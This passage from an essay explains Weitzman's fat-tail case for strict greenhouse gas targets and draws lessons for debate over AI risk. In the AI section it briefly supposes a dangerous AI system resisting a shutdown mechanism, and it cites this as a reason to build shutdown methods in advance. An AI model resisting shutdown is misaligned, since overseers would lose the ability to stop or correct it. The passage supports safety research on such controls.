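Many governments have paid more attention to targets for limiting warming than to the social cost of carbon. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, Weitzman (2010) argued that the main reason for a strict target is to prevent extreme warming. He calculated how likely extreme warming would be if greenhouse gases settled at various concentrations, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent.

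In his example, climate change does no damage for 150 years, and then all the damage arrives at once. It follows the steep damage function that Roe and Bauman also used, in which 6°C of warming halves consumption. Consumption otherwise grows by 2 percent a year, and η is 3. The last column uses the lognormal curve and gives the share of consumption that people would give up, now and forever, to avoid all climate change.

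| Concentration | Median warming | Chance of 6°C or more, lognormal | Chance of 6°C or more, Pareto | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 2.1°C | 0.3% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 500 ppm | 2.5°C | 1% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 550 ppm | 2.9°C | 3% | 6% | 2.4% |
| 650 ppm | 3.6°C | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 750 ppm | 4.3°C | 19% | 18% | 42% |

When the concentration rises from 450 to 750 ppm, median warming only doubles, but on the lognormal curve a rise of 6°C becomes about 60 times as likely. Keeping the concentration at 550 instead of 750 ppm would be worth 41 percent of consumption, even at the example's discount rate of 6 percent a year, which makes damage in 150 years count about a ten-thousandth as much as the same damage today.

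The same figures give much less support to the targets governments have adopted, 2°C and 1.5°C, which are about the median warming at 450 and 400 ppm. Going from 500 to 450 ppm is worth only about half a percent of consumption, and going on to 400 ppm adds 0.05 percent, because limiting concentrations to 500 ppm already removes most of the risk of extreme warming. Weitzman left out the cost of meeting each target, so his figures do not identify the best one, but in this example the tail is mainly a reason to stay below roughly 550 ppm.

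Weitzman's results also depend heavily on the inputs. At 750 ppm, willingness to pay is 19 percent with a thin-tailed normal curve and 73 percent with a Pareto curve. With η = 2 and Nordhaus's rate of pure time preference, 1.5 percent a year, willingness to pay falls to about 1 percent. Weitzman considered this lack of robustness his main finding.

The actual temperature targets have other origins. In the 1970s Nordhaus pointed out that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. This resembles Weitzman's concern about conditions nobody has experienced, but it does not require a fat tail. The European Union adopted 2°C as its goal in 1996, 13 years before Weitzman published the theorem. Small island states campaigned for 1.5°C because rising seas threaten their survival. They were worried about what would probably happen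 at 2°C rather than a small chance of something much worse. The Paris Agreement of 2015 included both figures.

Tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, are another common reason for strict targets. They seem closer to tail reasoning, though some of them are not very unlikely. In an expert survey cited by the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, estimates of the chance of triggering a collapse of the Greenland ice sheet ranged from 33 to 73 percent if the world warmed by a further 1.5 to 3°C by 2100.

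### Language, numbers and laws

Wagner and Weitzman took the argument to general readers in *Climate Shock* (2015), which presents climate change as a problem of insurance against the worst outcomes. The book made the longlist for that year's Financial Times and McKinsey business book award. In Insurance Journal's *It's Right to Worry About Nightmare Climate Scenarios* (2021), Wagner credited Weitzman with making economists think about how bad warming could get and with shifting the burden of proof to those who say that extremes do not matter.

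Wagner is not a neutral judge of Weitzman, his co-author, but government documents support what he says about economists' language. The 2010 group discussed the theorem within a year of its publication, and the 2023 report describes its own results as having "long right tails". But Weitzman did not persuade everyone to shift the burden of proof. The 2010 group treated that question as open and kept its average as the central value.

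He had less influence on the official estimates, none of which used his theorem. The group chose the most skewed of its four curves and added a fourth value, but climate science and ordinary risk aversion also supported both choices.

The evidence suggests that fat-tail arguments had little or no influence on laws. Hahn and Ritz believed that the social cost of carbon had hardly affected which regulations agencies considered, because laws and court decisions generally determine that. The main temperature targets also have other origins. A general fear of catastrophe may have had some influence on laws, but that fear is older than the theorem.

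Andrew Leigh's lecture in May 2026 is a recent example of the argument reaching a government minister. Leigh, a minister in Australia's Treasury portfolio, told economists that their profession had largely neglected human extinction. He cited Jones's finding that large spending on AI safety could be justified even if future generations are given no weight. According to the Australian Treasury transcript, he said the finding echoed the intuition behind Weitzman's theorem but did not rely on it. He was right to separate the two, because Jones's model has no fat tail.

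Leigh added that abandoning cost-benefit analysis because the probabilities are uncertain would leave economists without a disciplined way to weigh such a loss. He said his aim was to bring extinction to economists' attention, and he did not announce a policy, so here too the influence has so far been on language.

### What people arguing about AI can learn

Anyone who estimates the harm from AI should publish the whole distribution, because a single percentile can be even more misleading for AI than for carbon. Suppose AI either causes extinction or does no harm. Raising the chance of extinction from 4 to 6 percent then moves the 95th-percentile loss from zero to the death of everyone. An average avoids this jump but does not distinguish frequent small accidents from one rare disaster, and the two may call for different precautions.

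A government also needs to decide in advance how it will use a figure for bad outcomes. The 2010 group urged agencies to consider the full range of values but did not tell them what to do if a regulation passed a cost-benefit test at $65 and failed at $21. An AI regulator that publishes a worst-case estimate without saying how to use it can expect officials to keep using the central estimate.

It also helps to show how much a policy would reduce the danger. Weitzman's table does this for greenhouse gas targets, and an AI equivalent would give the estimated chance of catastrophe with and without a policy such as mandatory testing or a capability limit. Those estimates would be much rougher than his, because no accepted model connects such policies to the chance of catastrophe. But to make them, people would have to state how effective they expect a policy to be, and Jones's results depend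 heavily on that input.

Some policies act directly on the tail, such as emergency geoengineering. Weitzman wanted researchers to study it, though he thought it too risky to be the main defence. His *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009) compared the climate to an ocean liner that cannot turn in time to avoid a disaster. A tested way to shut down a dangerous AI system would have a similar purpose, but it would have to work within hours or days, possibly while the system resisted, so developers would need to do the research before an emergency.

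Advocates who rely on the tail also risk their credibility if the tail later narrows. The curve that the US government chose in 2010 gave a 5 percent chance of climate sensitivity above 7.1°C, and by 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had lowered that threshold to 5°C. There is no good evidence that this narrowing caused the later reversals in US policy, so a loss of credibility is plausible but unproven. Wagner himself had changed his emphasis by 2021. Weitzman used to say that the British economist Nicholas Stern was "right for the wrong reasons" in calling for strong action. Wagner suggested that the same might prove true of Weitzman, because the floods and heatwaves already happening made a stronger case for insurance than warming centuries away.

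Estimates of AI risk could change faster than estimates of climate sensitivity, since developers release new models every few months. Advocates can guard against such changes by checking whether a policy is still worthwhile without the fat tail. In Weitzman's example, people would still give up 19 percent of consumption under the thin-tailed curve to avoid the effects of 750 ppm, so an advocate who used that figure would have had little to retract. Advocates can also say in advance which test results would make them lower their estimates.

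Warnings of catastrophe do not reliably increase public support. In small experiments published in 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that dire messages about warming increased scepticism about it among people who strongly believed that the world is just. Messages that ended with possible solutions did not have this effect. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported a much larger test of 11 approaches, with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Frightening information was the most effective at getting people to share climate messages on social media. Support for climate policy rose most when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation, but even then it rose by less than 3 percent. None of the approaches made people put more effort into a task that paid for planting trees.

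Newer evidence on AI comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who reported in 2025 that headlines about existential risk made people more worried about an AI catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This should reassure those who fear that talk of extinction distracts the public, but people can be concerned about AI without supporting a particular law. The climate experiments suggest that advocates should test directly whether their messages affect that support, and that a warning may work better if it comes with a precaution people could take.
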